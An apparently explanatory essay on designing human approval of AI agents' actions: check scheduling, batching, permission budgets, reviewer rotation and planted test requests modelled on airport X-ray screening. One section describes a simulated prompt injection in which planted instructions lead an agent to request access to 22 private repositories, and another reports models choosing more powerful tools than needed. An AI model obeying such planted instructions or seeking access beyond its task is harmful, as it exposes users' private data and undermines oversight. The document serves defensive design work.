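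Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the published schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

The equation shows why there is no check after step 4. From step 3, a single check at the end gives an expected time of about 2.4 units, excluding corrections. Adding a check after step 4 raises this to about 3.0, because errors are too rare for the extra check to save time overall. But by the same calculation, the check after step 3 isn't worthwhile either, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for justifying that schedule.

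The agent should stop for confirmation much less often when its steps are more reliable. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less. At 99%, it placed only one, at the end.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

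This experiment provides good evidence for checking an agent's work early, but little evidence about approval fatigue. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully, and a session lasted only about 15 minutes. The experiment also had no group that checked every step.

The model can't be used to decide when to ask about irreversible actions, because it assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. Its checks also come after the agent has acted, but an irreversible action needs approval beforehand.

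This problem is easier to overlook when agents are more accurate. If each of 16 steps is 99% reliable, about one run in seven still contains an error, yet the model schedules only the final check. That schedule is sensible when an agent is filling a shopping cart but dangerous when it is changing a customer database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could have mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A team could use their model to schedule checks on repairable work and keep a separate budget for approvals of irreversible actions.

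### Plan approval and batching

Plan approval reduces the total number of confirmation requests, while severity tiers and varied appearance can only help people notice the important ones. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, and the large savings from catching early errors suggest that checking before work begins is worthwhile. Irreversible steps within the plan would still need their own requests.

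Batching presents several requests together. Jarmak has a group of agents that handle mechanical work alone and save questions of judgement for a morning list. Only suspected bad decisions and questions about scope or trust justify waking a person. Each of these requests must include a question the person can answer in one line, the available options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. Jarmak hasn't measured whether this improves decisions or saves time, and batching works only for actions that can wait.

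A batch can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in single requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) simulates an attack on an agent that is summarizing a software project's open issues. Planted instructions make the agent ask for access to the user's private code repositories, one after another. The system combines 22 of these requests into one. A request to read a single repository might look routine, but a request to read 22 private ones during a summary of public issues is plainly odd.

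If the user sees the 22 requests separately and catches 13.6% of them, the user would refuse about three and the attacker would get the other 19, whereas with a batch the attacker gets all or none. Batching therefore helps if people refuse the suspicious batch more often than they refuse a single request. That seems likely in this example, but Parkinson and colleagues leave the question to future user studies.

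Batching unrelated requests could make matters worse, because a user with a single "approve all" button can miss one dangerous action among twenty harmless ones. It is safer to group requests that serve the same purpose and let the user refuse them individually.

### A price that rises with each request

If requests drew on a limited budget, an agent would bear some of the burden on users' attention that Herley described. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Each borrowed permission draws on a budget that gradually refills. The system grants permissions that the budget covers, within limits the owner has set, and asks the owner only when the budget is too low.

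Repeated requests cost more. The system multiplies the price of a new permission by

1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T)

where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and "age" is the time since each was made. In the worked example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes. A request made a moment ago therefore adds 25% to the price of the next, and one made half an hour ago adds 12.5%.

In the simulated attack, the agent asks for access to another repository every minute. By the eighth, its borrowed permissions use 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5. The budget can't cover the ninth, so that request goes to the owner, as do the next 21. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

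The price limited how much private code the agent could read and for how long, but a fixed rule kept it from publishing the code. The rule forbids any session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out.

Making each successive request harder to send would be a sensible defence against repeated requests like those in the Uber breach, which took the attacker almost no effort. A tool could likewise count each interruption by an agent more heavily than the last and, once the total reached a limit, hold further requests for a batch.

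It is unclear whether agents would try to save their budget. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases, though those models may not have been shown any price. An attacker could also make an agent spend its budget to block legitimate work. The proposal has been simulated only with invented settings. Its designers say that irreversible actions should be forbidden or need approval every time.

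### Rotating reviewers

Airports limit how long one person looks at X-ray images. At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, security screeners moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes.

Even 20 minutes may be too long at a busy checkpoint. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high.

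A company with several reviewers could rotate them in a similar way, perhaps after a set number of requests rather than a set time. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests changing reviewers well before 50 requests, but any specific number would be a guess.

Rotation also means that someone who takes over an agent's requests may not know what the user wanted or what the agent has already done, so each request would have to include those facts. This problem matters less at airports, where a screener can judge a bag without knowing about the previous one.

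### Planted threats in airport screening

A planted test request looks like a real request for a dangerous action, but approving it does nothing. Planted tests make dangerous-looking requests less rare and show whether people are still reading the requests they approve. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

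Airports have used planted threats for decades. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few planted items must have more training.

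Planted images measure skill poorly when they are too easy. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared 333 screeners' scores on odd and even days. The two sets of scores should agree if they reflect lasting differences in skill, but their correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data, because nearly everyone found nearly all the planted items. With harder images and a different group of 74 screeners, the correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and above 0.9 with six.

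Buser and colleagues had far more data, with 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. About 100 images per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance, provided that screeners found fewer than 90% of the items on average.

Scores on planted images also predicted which screeners would find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. This is strong evidence that these scores measure something useful, even though screeners in an earlier study considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. The study doesn't show that planting images improves detection, because it had no comparison group of screeners who saw none. Laboratory research on rare targets gives a reason to expect some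 improvement.

The American experience shows that planting tests isn't enough by itself. In 2016, the congressional watchdog GAO found that some airports had not sent their test results to the national database, which limited how far the Transportation Security Administration could use them to improve training. GAO also reported that government testers still found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017.

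### Planted requests for agent approvals

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for people who approve agents' actions at banks. The system would occasionally show a harmless but clearly incorrect action and block it if the reviewer approved. They also propose recording how long reviewers take and how often reviewers edit or reject an action.

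If the records showed that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as working without a person approving each step, regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues have no results yet, but their rule would keep a company from claiming human approval as a safeguard when nobody is really reviewing the requests.

Planted requests take time and use up some of the budget. At about the airport rate, someone who gets 100 real requests a day would also get three planted ones. These would take less than two minutes a day at 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain's best screen. By the rule at the start of this section, they are worth including if they raise the catch rate on real requests enough that the harm prevented outweighs the two minutes lost.

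### Measuring a team's own catch rate

A team can measure its catch rate by occasionally replacing the text of a real request with that of a dangerous one, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The tool should discard the answer, tell the person it was a test, and then show the real request. People should know that tests happen but not when. The tests should come at random times, including late in the day, and vary in difficulty, because someone who refuses to erase a whole disk may still approve a subtle data leak.

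The team should also count how many harmless requests people refuse. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, individual screeners raised the alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags without a planted item, so some of the differences in their scores may reflect how readily they raised the alarm rather than how skilled they were.

The number of tests needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. For a measured catch rate c and n tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). The table assumes a catch rate of 50% and three tests per person each day.

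| Tests | Margin of error | Working days, one person | Working days, team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 34 | 4 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 134 | 14 |

About 100 tests are therefore enough for a usable estimate of a whole team's catch rate. With 20, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate as low as 86%. The margins of error are somewhat too narrow for a team, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

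Judging individuals takes more tests. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training. By the standard formula they use, if 100 tests per person give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 nearly 390. These numbers come from airport screening, and people who approve agents' actions may differ from one another more or less than screeners do.

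To decide how many confirmation requests to make, a team needs to know how its catch rate changes with the number of requests. It could randomly assign people to receive either 10 or 60 requests a day for several weeks, with the same number of planted tests in each group. If the true catch rates were 17% and 5%, about 105 tests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 per group.

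Suppose the team finds a catch rate of 40% with 10 requests and 15% with 60. Even ignoring the burden of the extra interruptions, 60 requests are better only if they cover more than about 2.7 times as much expected harm as 10 do. The team would have to repeat the measurement after a major change to the agent or the approval screen. If it stopped planting tests, dangerous requests would become rare again and the catch rate would probably fall.
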